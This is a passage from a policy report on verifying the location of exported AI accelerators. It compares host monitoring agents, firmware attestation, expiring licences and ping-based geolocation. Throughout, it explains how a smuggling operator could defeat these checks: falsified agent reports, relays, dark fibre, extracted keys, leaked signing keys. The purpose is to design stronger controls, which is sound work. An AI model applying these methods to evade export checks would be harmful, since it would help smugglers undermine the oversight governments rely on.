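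The security firm Lava reported results from such a search in October 2026. It looked for exposed copies of DCGM Exporter, which Thoughtworks' *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter* (2025) describes as an open-source tool that converts data from DCGM into standard monitoring formats. Fleet Intelligence also uses DCGM. Some operators had left the tool open to the internet without a password, so anyone could read the model and unique identifier of each GPU. The 32 restricted B300s were among 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at addresses that databases place in China, according to The Vanguard USA. The 4,724 included 374 Blackwell GPUs, about 86% of which were in sets of eight, as in a typical AI server.

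Lava warned that locating a chip by its address "is not definitive" and that its finding did not establish any export violation. The warning is right, but a Chinese address is stronger evidence of a chip's location than an address elsewhere, because a smuggler has a good reason to hide a Chinese address and almost none to fake one. A restricted chip that appears to be in China therefore justifies an investigation, even though an innocent explanation remains possible. A chip that appears to be in Malaysia may be there, or its owner may be using a proxy.

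The identifiers may be more useful than the addresses. If Nvidia can match them to its sales records, investigators could ask the original buyer to produce those exact chips. But the method misses any operator who puts a password on the monitoring tool or closes it to the internet.

### What software gains and gives up

The main advantage of this software is that it is quick to install. An operator that already manages its servers centrally could probably install the agent on all 1,250 machines within days, without new hardware or visits from engineers. Nvidia expects the agent to use less than 500 MB of memory and less than 1% of a server's processor time, so the customer would hardly notice it.

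Software is also easy to correct. Nvidia used ordinary updates to fix two faults listed in its release notes. One gave duplicate serial numbers for its GB200 GPUs, which an export auditor could easily have mistaken for fraud. The other stopped the agent from sending the initial details of a whole server if the management library could not see one of its GPUs. Monitoring software can also add security holes. Lava found a flaw in DCGM Exporter that let an outsider crash the monitoring without a password, and Nvidia fixed it in a later version.

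Customers can read the agent's source code and save its output to a file to see what leaves their machines, which matters to buyers who fear hidden access. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia over whether location features could act as backdoors, which Nvidia denied. A published, read-only program addresses that worry better than secret firmware would, but it also gives a dishonest owner working code to imitate.

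The main weakness is that the owner can remove the software or make it send false reports. One command stops the agent, and another deletes its enrolment. The verifier will notice the missing reports if it checks them against its own list of chips, but it won't notice a modified agent that keeps sending plausible data about unsigned chips. Software restrictions can also fail by accident. In 2021 Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on a new gaming card, but a test driver it released within weeks removed the limit.

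### Which of the fleet's targets software can meet

The answer depends mostly on the operator, so the table compares an operator who reports honestly with the covert operator described in the requirement, who can spend up to $10 million.

| Target | Honest operator | Covert operator |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip outside destinations of concern | Supported by address and label, but not proved | Not met |
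| Reply comes from the listed chip, with approved firmware | Signed on Blackwell and newer; the owner's word on older chips | Met only on Blackwell and newer |
| At least 90% of missing chips flagged, if 100 or more are gone | Met, with an independent list of serial numbers | Not met |
| Notice within 14 days | Met, since reports arrive hourly | Met only if the missing chips fall silent |
| At most 12 false alarms a year | Possible with careful alarm rules | Same |
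| Never disables a chip | Met | Met |
| No models, training data or details of customers' work | Met if the operator limits the data sent | Same |

The economics favor an operator who cheats. Suppose a modified agent costs $100,000 to write and nothing to copy. At the assumed profit of $10,000 per diverted chip, it pays for itself after ten chips. On older accelerators, the operator could then fake reports for every chip he sells. On Blackwell, he would have to maintain a working connection to each diverted chip so that it could keep signing. That makes a large diversion more awkward and gives investigators more to find, but he could easily afford it. The obvious next step is to measure how long the signed reply takes to arrive, because a relay that changes the address cannot remove the travel time.

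The time limit is easy to meet if the operator is honest. An alarm after seven days of silence leaves another seven for someone to call or visit the operator. The limit on false alarms is harder to meet because one failed server stops eight accelerators from reporting. If each chip raised its own alarm, two unexplained server failures in a year would produce 16 false alarms, above the limit of 12. Counting one alarm per server would allow one such failure a month.

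Meeting the data target would require changing Fleet Intelligence's default settings, because its records of memory use, temperature and power can reveal when a customer is running large jobs. The operator can stop the agent from sending these metrics. For export control, the verifier needs only the inventory, the public address and, where the chip supports it, the signed evidence.

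## Firmware attestation and firmware licences

Firmware attestation avoids the main weakness of a host agent, because the chip signs its own statement and a dishonest owner can only withhold it. A firmware licence adds a penalty by stopping the chip from working unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run. A chip maker can deliver either one to accelerators already in service, but only if their silicon contains the required keys and protected memory.

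### From the factory key to the verdict

Nvidia publishes only part of its attestation design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together much of the rest for the H100 by reading the open parts of the driver, intercepting its traffic with the chip and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. By their account and Nvidia's documentation, a check of one H100 has seven steps:

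1. **Factory key.** During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private key into fuses, tiny elements in the silicon that nobody can reset. Each chip has its own key, and only one small security processor on the die can read it.
2. **Certificate.** Nvidia signs a certificate, a statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU. Two intermediate certificates link it to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, because a modified driver could supply a false one.
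3. **Measurement.** As the chip starts, it checks the signature on each stage of its firmware and computes a hash, a short number that changes if the code changes. It combines its fused secret with some of these hashes to create a second key pair, the attestation key, which the factory key certifies.
4. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a new random number.
5. **Signed reply.** The chip returns a report signed with the attestation key. It contains the random number and 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.
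6. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signatures and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates. It then downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct hashes for that firmware and driver, and compares them with the report.
7. **Verdict.** One mismatch is enough for a fail. Besides the overall result, Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists separate fields for the chip's identifier, its firmware version, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging functions are enabled.

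An export-control verifier must choose the random number itself. In ordinary use, the customer renting the machine chooses it and has no reason to cheat. If the operator of the example fleet could choose the numbers, he could have a chip sign 365 replies in one afternoon, sell the chip, and submit one reply a day for a year. As with the host agent, the verifier should also check each identifier against its own list.

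The messages follow an open standard, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). The industry association DMTF maintains it and last revised version 1.2 in October 2025 (*Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*). ISO/IEC published it as an international standard in February 2026 (*Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*). For its network devices, Nvidia (2025) lists SPDM commands that fetch certificates, send a challenge and request measurements. A regulator could therefore ask several chip makers for the same kind of exchange, but each maker would still have to publish the correct hashes for its own firmware.

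Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes three services that Nvidia runs for this purpose. One publishes the reference hashes, another reports revoked certificates, and the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service does the comparison and returns a signed verdict. According to the privacy notice in Nvidia's *Introduction*, the attestation service also collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. An agency can do the comparison elsewhere, but it still depends on Nvidia. Intel's verifier, for example, can check GPU evidence locally but gets the reference hashes and revocation status from Nvidia.

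The example requirement allows this because it names the chip's maker as a trusted party, but outsiders can't examine most of what they are trusting. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's patents even contradict an Nvidia talk about which processor on the chip performs attestation. An agency should ask for an audit of the closed firmware before approving a mechanism that depends on it.

### What Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell can prove

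| | Ampere | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed report of identity and firmware | Proof of concept | Yes | Yes, by the same procedure |
| Fleet Intelligence requests it | No | No | Yes |
| Commercial confidential-computing mode | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use for a retrofit | Rely on inspection and records | Needs Nvidia's separate attestation tools | Available through Fleet Intelligence |

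Hopper chips have the keys needed for more attestation than Fleet Intelligence offers, so the gap is in the monitoring product rather than the silicon. Nvidia's revocation service has covered H100 device certificates since July 2023, according to Nvidia's *Releases*, and Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* says the single-GPU procedure is identical on Hopper and Blackwell. An operator retrofitting H100s could therefore provide signed identities without replacing any hardware.

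Gu and colleagues describe attestation on the H100, a Hopper GPU, as part of confidential-computing mode, which extends a trusted execution environment from the server's processor to the GPU. Fleet Intelligence performs its check on Blackwell with that mode switched off, but a Hopper operator may have to switch it on for attestation, even though customers did not ask for it and it slows some of their work.

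Ampere's support for attestation is weaker. In the undated thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* on Nvidia's developer forum, a reply describes Ampere's version of SPDM as "more of a proof-of-concept". *GPU Claims* lists Ampere as an accepted architecture, so some verification software may recognise it. Unless a test on installed chips succeeds, a regulator should assume that Ampere accelerators cannot prove their identity remotely.

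According to the same Nvidia page, the architecture check passes only for Ampere or Hopper, although Nvidia supports Blackwell. A verifier that followed the page exactly would reject every Blackwell chip.

### What confidential-computing mode costs

The mode encrypts data travelling between the server's processor and the GPU, and on recent systems also between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared runs with the mode on and off on one server with eight B200s, a Blackwell model. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in low figures, but they also report the bad ones:

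| Work on B200s | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU answering requests, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Large model answering requests on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| One GPU answering requests, unpatched software with standard settings | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Computation inside the GPU hardly slows. Most of the delay comes from communication, because each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test that sent about 181 commands per step, the mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the commands, each step took only 4% longer. Training is harder to tune because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted results.

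The tests covered a single server, so they did not include traffic between servers, which large training runs depend on. They also did not include the time needed for attestation and start-up, or Hopper, where an operator is most likely to need the mode for attestation.

If the example fleet only trained models and lost 10% of its speed, it would lose the work of 1,000 accelerators. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each, that is $48,000 a day or $17.5 million a year, which is more than the adversary in the example could gain from 1,000 diverted chips. Running a training fleet permanently in this mode just to get signed identities would not be worth the cost. The cost could be acceptable for a fleet that mostly answers requests.

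A Hopper operator might avoid most of the loss by briefly switching each server into the mode and back. This looks possible because the setting takes effect when the GPU resets, but nobody appears to have tested it for export control. Weekly checks would just meet the time limit, because a chip removed right after one check would miss the next one seven days later, and the operator would then have seven days to find or repair it. However, each switch would interrupt the customer's work.

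### Updates, rollback and owners who never update

A signed update can give an installed chip any function that its existing processors and memory can perform. For example, the chip could start counting operations, signing replies to timing requests, checking for a licence or including another field in its attestation report. The update cannot add a missing factory key, a tamper sensor or more fuses.

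According to Gu and colleagues, some of the H100's firmware comes with the driver, which loads it from the server at start-up. This makes updates easy to distribute, because operators already install new drivers. It also means the owner keeps copies of old versions, whose signatures remain valid.

Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling older firmware. Each release has a version number, and the chip stores the lowest version it will accept in a counter that can only increase. If version 8 introduces a licence check, the chip will reject version 7 once the stored minimum is 8, even though version 7 is signed. The owner has to install version 8 and raise the minimum, and the verifier should then ask for signed evidence of both.

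Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists rollback protection and key revocation, as Petrie (2024) notes in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* also says that rollback from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported" on Hopper systems using Nvidia's secure modes. This might mean that the chip blocks rollback or only that Nvidia won't help with it, so a regulator should have someone test it. The protection also has to cover the firmware that arrives with the driver, not just the copy stored on the board.

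One careless release can defeat the scheme. If a chip runs version 8 and the maker signs a version 9 without the licence check, the chip will accept it because its version number is higher. Nvidia undid its own mining limit in a similar way. Petrie wants every version tested thoroughly before release, because a chip that never installs the fix could run a flawed version indefinitely.

A chip keeps working if its owner never updates the firmware, because the firmware has no expiry date and the stored minimum version doesn't change. Nvidia can revoke the reference hashes for an old version. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that the owner must then switch to another version. But revocation only makes attestation fail, and the chip still computes for anyone who doesn't need it to pass.

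Pressure on the owner to update has to come from outside the chip. Petrie suggests a legal duty to update or, failing that, making updates a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in later export applications. This should work on the operator of the example fleet, who wants more chips and whose refusal would be visible, but it won't work on somebody in China who bought smuggled accelerators last year. An update can protect only the chips whose owners install it before any diversion.

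### Licences that run out

Firmware licences come from offline licensing, which Aarne and colleagues at CNAS and Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, both proposed in 2024. Their reports surveyed many mechanisms and left the detailed design open. Petrie then worked out a minimal version for existing chips, intended to stop unapproved users rather than to assess what approved users compute.

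In his design, a licence is a small file containing a chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which the maker's signature protects from changes.

When the chip starts, it searches its memory for an unused licence. It checks the regulator's signature, the identifier, the allowance, and whether the licence number is higher than any it has used before. If these checks pass, the chip records the number and starts counting down the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and searches for another licence, without which it cannot compute.

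Petrie's licences limit cycles because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks time in use. His sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last 7.7 days on a chip running continuously at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second. A licence for 90 days of running would need about 1.17 × 10<sup>16</sup> cycles. A chip that is switched off while being smuggled uses none of its licence.

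If the record of used licences sits in ordinary memory, an owner could restore an earlier copy and use the same licence again. Petrie prefers to record each licence in the one-way fuses that also store the minimum firmware version. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits, which limits how many licences it can accept in its lifetime.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends periodic authorisation to make smuggled hardware less useful over time. It presents such firmware measures as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as perfect security. This is the right standard, because a regulator can withhold a licence only after learning that something is wrong.

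In April 2024, Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version and 12 for deployment. Nvidia still said in December 2025 that its GPUs had no kill switches, so the obstacle is probably not just engineering time. A licence would also break the example requirement's rule that the mechanism must never disable a chip. The calculation below shows what the regulator would gain by dropping that rule.

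### A 90-day permit for the example fleet

Assume that the chip keeps its unused allowance when it restarts, and that the regulator sends each new permit 14 days before the old one should run out. The regulator notices a missing chip 14 days after its removal and stops renewing. The longest that a diverted chip can run is then

*P* + *R* + *D* = 90 + 14 + 14 = 118 days

where *P* is the length of the permit, *R* the lead time for renewal and *D* the time to notice. In the worst case, the operator removes a chip that has 28 days left and receives its next permit on the fourteenth day, just before the regulator notices. A 30-day permit would reduce the total to 58 days but triple the number of renewals.

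A buyer who expects four years of use would get only about 8% of that in 118 days. This should sharply reduce the price of a smuggled chip and the smuggler's profit. But if nobody notices the removal, *D* has no limit, because the operator can keep requesting permits for the missing chip and email them to its new owner. A licence therefore needs a separate way to detect diversion, such as timed replies or inspections.

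An important difference in Petrie's minimal version is that a chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off. This helps enforcement because a smuggler has to unplug the chip to move it. The chip would arrive with only its unused permits, each of which would give the new owner 90 days. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its earlier permits before they issue more.

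Each restart would use up a permit, even for an honest operator. With 64 spare fuse bits and one bit per permit, a chip that restarted only when its permit ran out could last almost 16 years, but one that restarted every week for maintenance would run out of bits in 64 weeks. The minimal version therefore doesn't look suitable for a busy data centre unless the chip has a lot of spare fuse memory or a secure way to save its allowance across restarts.

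A lost connection matters less than one might expect, because the chip needs no network between renewals. With the 14-day lead, an outage of up to two weeks costs nothing. Suppose that no permits reach the example fleet for 20 days, starting when renewals are due:

| Arrangement | Chips that stop | Lost rental income at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All permits end on the same day | 10,000, for six days | $2.88 million |
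| Permits end evenly over 90 days | About 667, for three days on average | $96,000 |

The second figure assumes that each customer uses only a few servers. In a training run across the whole fleet, one stopped accelerator could interrupt all the others, so it may be better to renew all the permits for a run together. The operator could also avoid the loss by carrying the files into the building. Petrie proposes email or a web portal for chips without a network connection. A long failure at the regulator is therefore the more serious risk.

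Chips without protected memory would be more exposed. For these chips, Petrie describes a version in which the chip creates a random request each time it starts and waits for the regulator to sign it. This prevents anyone from reusing an old permit, but a power cut followed by a network failure would leave all 10,000 accelerators idle, at a cost of $480,000 a day.

### Bugs, leaked keys and physical access

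Firmware faults can look like diversion. One firmware release for Hopper servers could make a GPU disappear from its machine during start-up in a protected mode, and Nvidia's compatibility page recommends a later version. In another case, Nvidia had permanently switched off faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs so that customers could keep using the GPUs. This changed their measurements, which older drivers did not recognise, so working GPUs failed attestation until their owners updated the driver.

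If only 13 of the 10,000 accelerators in the example had such a repair and each raised one alarm, the total would exceed the limit of 12 false alarms a year. The verifier should therefore check which measurement failed and compare it with the maker's known faults before calling anyone. Under a licence scheme, the regulator must also decide whether an unexplained failure justifies letting a customer's chips stop.

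The damage from a leaked key depends on which key it is:

| Leaked key | What its holder can do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's factory key | Impersonate that chip | Revoke the chip's certificate |
| A key with which the maker certifies chips | Create false identities | Revoke its certificate, which also fails honest chips certified with it |
| The maker's firmware-signing key | Make altered firmware look genuine | Make chips reject the key, usually through an update |
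| The regulator's licence key | Issue permits for any chip in the scheme | Put a new public key in updated firmware |

The last two are far more dangerous than a single chip's key, because the attack takes almost no effort to repeat. The remedy also works only if owners install the update, and those who profit from the leak won't. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two out of three, so that one stolen key isn't enough. An employee of the chip maker could cause similar damage without stealing a key, by slipping a backdoor into firmware that the company then signs.

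A signing certificate for Nvidia's Windows drivers leaked, and criminals used it to sign malware. Tyson warned in *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* that revoking the certificate might block older, legitimate drivers. The certificate does not sign GPU firmware, but if a firmware-signing key leaked, a regulator would face the same choice between leaving it valid and disrupting honest users.

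Researchers showed in 2025 that physical access to a server can undermine some of the attestation that confidential computing relies on. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model builds on those of Intel and AMD and excludes sophisticated physical attacks. It therefore doesn't cover such attacks by the operator in the example, and the regulator would have to guard against them with inspections or with enclosures that keep him from the memory bus.

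If a chip's key leaks and somebody finds out, Nvidia can revoke the chip's certificate or place it on hold. A hold produces a warning in the verdict, and the regulator should decide in advance whether to treat that as a failure. The verifier can look for indirect signs of a leak, such as replies under the same identity from two distant networks on the same day, but an operator who sends all the replies through one computer would leave no such trace.

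## Checking location by timing a chip's replies

Ping-based location verification adds timing to remote attestation. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to come back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the response time limits how far away it can have been. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the idea to Find My, Apple's service for locating lost phones and earphones, though timing is much less precise. It can't locate a chip to a particular street, but it can often show that the chip is not in China.

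### From milliseconds to kilometres

Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Light in ordinary glass fibre covers about 200 km. The random number has to reach the chip and the answer has to return, so the chip is at most half as far away as a signal could travel in the measured time:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

where *d* is the distance from the landmark to the chip, *v* the speed of the signal and *t* the round-trip time. Each millisecond of round trip therefore allows 100 km in fibre, or 150 km at the speed of light in a vacuum.

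Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a signed reply from one chip in the example fleet after 4 milliseconds (ms). The chip is within 400 km if the signal travelled through ordinary fibre all the way, and within 600 km whatever the medium. Hainan, an island in the far south of China, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot have been there when it answered, let alone on the Chinese mainland.

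| Round trip to Singapore | Limit in fibre | Limit in a vacuum | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | In or near Singapore |
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | Not in China |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Not in China, but only if the signal used fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Could be in China |

A 30 ms reply does not establish a chip's location. It could come over fibre from a chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 km from Singapore, or from a compliant chip a few hundred kilometres away whose traffic takes a detour. IAPS warns in a design document that internet providers in regions with less developed networks may route domestic traffic through other countries. The verifier should record such a reply as "location not shown" and try again, preferably from another landmark.

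The vacuum speed is safer for deciding whether a chip passes because, although most internet traffic travels in fibre, an owner can send part of it by radio or satellite, which is faster. The longest reply time that counts as proof, in milliseconds, is the distance in kilometres from the landmark to the nearest destination of concern, divided by 150. For Hainan, that gives about 13 ms. However, the example requirement covers every destination of concern, and Myanmar, which is also under an American arms embargo, begins about 1,100 km from Singapore. The limit for the fleet is therefore 7 ms, and the 4 ms reply still passes.

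### Why an owner can add delay but not remove it

An owner can easily delay a chip's reply, for instance by holding the message back or sending it through a proxy, but this only widens the circle in which the chip could be. To make a distant chip look close, the owner would have to make the reply arrive sooner than light could carry it. They can't send the reply early, because it must contain a random number that the landmark has just chosen.

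Timing therefore detects the relay that defeats an address check. If the operator moves a chip to Hainan and leaves a computer in the licensed data centre to forward its messages, the landmark still receives replies from a Southeast Asian address. But the random number must travel on to Hainan and the signature must come back. This round trip takes at least 13 ms in a vacuum and 20 ms in fibre, so the chip fails the 7 ms test.

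A verifier gives up some of this protection if it relies on typical internet speeds. In the design that IAPS describes, landmarks first time one another, and the results are used to draw a curve of maximum distance for each delay, with about 95% of the measurements below it. This produces smaller circles, because real traffic queues and takes detours. But the circle can be too small if a chip's replies travel faster than usual, which an owner could arrange by leasing dark fibre, spare cable that carries only his own signals. If the curve allowed 60 km per millisecond (an invented figure), a 30 ms reply would seem to place a chip within 1,800 km of Singapore, even though a private cable could have carried it from 3,000 km away.

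IAPS expects such attacks to need significant resources and to risk discovery through other checks. That is probably true for most smugglers, but the operator in the example can spend up to $10 million. For this fleet, the verifier should use the speed of light in a vacuum to decide which chips pass, and use the calibrated curve only to choose which ones to look at first.

The timing check depends on the signing key staying in the chip. If the operator copied the key to an ordinary computer in the licensed building, that computer could reply in 4 ms while the chip ran in Hainan. Most accelerators cannot run a network connection, so in IAPS's design the server's processor handles the messages. The processor may only relay what the accelerator has signed, and must have no way to copy the key or use it remotely.

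Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, which is the most serious technical objection to timing. A cheap extraction method that worked on many chips would make the fleet's timings worthless, and the landmarks would record nothing unusual. A copied key might be detectable at first, because an ordinary computer can probably sign faster than an accelerator's small security processor, but a careful attacker would add the missing delay.

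The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature, and each millisecond adds 150 km to the circle's radius. If signing took 20 ms, even a chip right next to the landmark would fail the check. Subtracting the usual signing time is risky, because an owner who got the chip to sign faster could keep it farther away than the check indicates.

A cryptographic technique called distance bounding takes the slow signature out of the timed exchange. The chip and the landmark first agree on a secret. The chip then answers each random number with a very short calculation using the secret, and signs a record of the whole exchange afterwards. The secret must never leave the chip, so this would need custom firmware. An agency should ask for the measured signing time of every installed chip model before it decides whether ordinary attestation is fast enough.

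### Landmarks and the daily check

A landmark can be a rented server in a commercial data centre, which saves building anything new. IAPS recommends sites with direct connections to the customers' internet providers, since a cloud company's private network can add delay. Adapted to the example fleet, its procedure looks like this:

1. The server opens an encrypted connection to one landmark, and the accelerator identifies itself with its factory certificate.
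2. That landmark passes the accelerator's network address to other landmarks near its claimed location.
3. Each landmark times about 20 replies and keeps the shortest. Congestion can only lengthen a round trip, so the shortest gives the tightest limit.
4. Each landmark converts its time into a maximum distance and signs the result.
5. The verifier works out where all the circles overlap and compares that area with the map of destinations of concern.
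6. If a chip doesn't pass, the verifier repeats the check over hours or days before it treats the result as suspicious.

The checks would generate little traffic. If each chip answered four landmarks once a day, the fleet would send 800,000 signed replies daily, or about nine a second in total across 1,250 servers.

Adding landmarks narrows down a chip's location, because the chip has to lie inside every landmark's circle. It also protects honest customers from a slow network route, because one fast reply is enough to rule out China, however slowly the chip replies to other landmarks. But a single landmark that reports false times could then clear a diverted chip, so a sensible rule would require fast replies to two landmarks hosted by different companies. Neither should be in the example operator's buildings, since that operator is itself a cloud company. IAPS also suggests running the landmarks'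 software in trusted execution environments, and favours a method by Sheng and colleagues that stays accurate when some landmarks are compromised.

A group of landmarks can locate a chip more precisely in some regions than in others. IAPS cites research by Kohls and Diaz that achieved accuracy within 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar results by Sheng and colleagues in the United States with 450. Europe and the United States have dense, direct networks, so these results are weak evidence for accuracy in Southeast Asia, and IAPS wants accuracy tested in each permitted country. The example fleet needs much less precision because China is so far away.

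Checking the location of a site near a border is much harder. Central Seoul is about 50 km from North Korea, so a landmark there would need a reply within a third of a millisecond, which an ordinary internet connection seldom manages. A landmark in the same building might be fast enough, but someone would have to make sure nobody moved it along with the chips. IAPS suggests placing more landmarks near such borders or adding satellite positioning with authenticated signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system, which would require the owner to install an antenna.

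### How CSET compared the methods

Of the methods in CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, only physical inspection and ping-based verification met all four of its criteria. The others fell short on security and, according to Tavenner's interview, some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

The report divides geolocation into three types: satellite positioning, methods that infer a location from nearby networks, and timing. Figures from IAPS's 2024 report show why a regulator might choose the least precise of them:

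| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3–100 m | An owner can fake the signal for about $200, and it may not reach a chip indoors |
| Nearby networks (mobile masts, wifi) | 50–500 m in most cities | It relies on insecure infrastructure and usually needs an added antenna |
| Timed replies | 10–1,000 km | It needs well-placed landmarks |

A GPS reading accurate to 3 m is useless if the owner made it up. IAPS considers the first two methods adequate only when the owner is very worried about being caught.

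In a companion piece on cost, CSET compared the two methods that passed, timing and physical inspection. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and, according to Tavenner, modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect in each scenario. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. CSET concludes that the best approach would probably be a timing system with a small number of physical inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections would be especially useful for following up on suspicious results. He also said that timing has serious limitations, and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling it would deter.

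Each of CSET's ten million scenarios is a set of assumptions, not an observation of smugglers. Any such comparison has to assume how many chips smugglers divert, what a visit costs, how many chips an inspector can check, and how often a smuggler defeats the timing check. The last assumption matters most. If smugglers could always fake a fast reply, timing would detect nothing, and an inspection that found even one chip would do better, however expensive it was. Inspections never did better in the simulation, so every scenario must have given timing a reasonable chance of success. CSET's result is therefore a good reason to prefer timing against smugglers who can't extract keys, but it isn't evidence of how many smugglers can.

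### What a location check costs

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only timing system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over four years, $1 million would come to $25 per chip per year for the example fleet alone, or 25 cents if the same system covered a million chips.

The estimate looks low for a system that an agency would use to accuse companies of smuggling. It probably leaves out the work of customers adjusting their networks and officials following up on missing replies.

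IAPS estimated the total cost of one system, while CSET compared how many diverted chips two methods would find per dollar spent. A method with a low total cost can still do badly in CSET's comparison if it rarely finds diverted chips.

A rough calculation for the example fleet makes CSET's ranking plausible. Inspectors would have to visit every two weeks to notice a loss within 14 days. If each inspection costs $50,000, including travel, staff and reports, 26 visits a year would cost $1.3 million for one site and $130 million for a hundred. Timing would need more landmarks for a hundred sites, but even at ten times IAPS's estimate, spread over four years, it would cost $2.5 million a year. Inspection becomes competitive only if visits are rare or the verifier has good reason to distrust the keys.

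### When no reply arrives

Timing can locate a chip only if it is switched on, connected and replying. Many chips leave the legal route before anyone installs them, while they are still in crates and can't reply. El Español reports that American authorities arrested a man on 1 October 2026 who is accused of sending GPU servers worth more than $300 million to China on shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore. If the allegation is right, a landmark in Singapore would probably have received no replies from those servers, rather than suspiciously slow ones.

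A regulator can narrow this gap by setting a deadline for each chip's first reply, counted from the day it leaves the factory or warehouse. Until the chip replies, evidence of its location has to come from shipping records and people. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies once sent employees to watch a production run and then follow the chips to their destination, accounting for every sealed crate. The article calls this expensive and open to abuse.

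The usual sign of diversion is therefore a missing reply, not a reply from China, because a buyer in Shenzhen has no reason to connect a smuggled accelerator to a landmark. But a chip may also stop replying because it has failed, a cable has been cut, or its owner has moved it. In April 2026 the Malaysian landlord of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, ended its data-centre contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Investigators in the United States and Singapore suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips, which it denies. A change of landlord on that scale could stop thousands of accelerators from replying for weeks, and the regulator could not tell from timing alone whether the tenant was honest.

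IAPS would require owners to report events such as a resale or decommissioning. In the example fleet, an owner who plans to move chips should give notice, list their serial numbers and get a date by which every chip must answer from its new site. If a chip stopped answering without notice, the seven-day period for repair would still start. The verifier can also record each chip's usual round-trip time, since a sudden change may mean that somebody has moved the chip. A new internet route can also change the time, so a change is a reason to ask the owner but doesn't prove that the chip has moved.

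Some customers keep their machines off the internet, often for good security reasons. CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits for them instead. At connected sites, the owner has to let the timing messages through the firewall, and critics worry that attackers could use this opening. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) is subtitled "Building an Attack Surface". The worry is reasonable but manageable. A small gateway could pass only the random number and the signed reply, to and from a short list of landmarks, though it would add a slight delay. The operator should be able to inspect the gateway's code, and the chip should accept no commands through it.

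Older accelerators also make a retrofit harder. Timing adds little on Ampere chips because they can't sign replies reliably, so a fast reply shows only that some computer is near Singapore. Hopper chips can sign, but perhaps only in confidential-computing mode. The location feature that Nvidia demonstrated in 2025 relies on its confidential-computing functions, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia expected to release it first on Blackwell and was exploring support for Hopper and Ampere.

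### Whether the method is ready

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the Act's mandates were new, untested and potentially infeasible. These are three separate complaints, and they deserve different answers.

The timing research that IAPS builds on goes back to 2001, when Padmanabhan and Subramanian published a study on locating internet computers. Having an AI chip sign the timed reply is newer, and no government has run such a system across a fleet of exported accelerators.

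It is partly fair to call the method "untested". Besides Nvidia's private demonstrations, the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* mentions one on the H100, and CAIS Action Fund says that working prototypes on Nvidia chips confirm that the method is feasible. However, both organisations support the Act, and a demonstration with a cooperative owner shows only that the parts work together. In a convincing test, an independent team would get some of the accelerators, full physical access and a budget, and would try to make a distant chip pass the location check.

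Whether timing is feasible depends on the site and the chip. Neither physics nor the network prevents it for Blackwell accelerators within a few hundred kilometres of Singapore, although the signing time still needs to be measured. The industry's doubts are well founded for a site outside Seoul or a fleet of Ampere chips.

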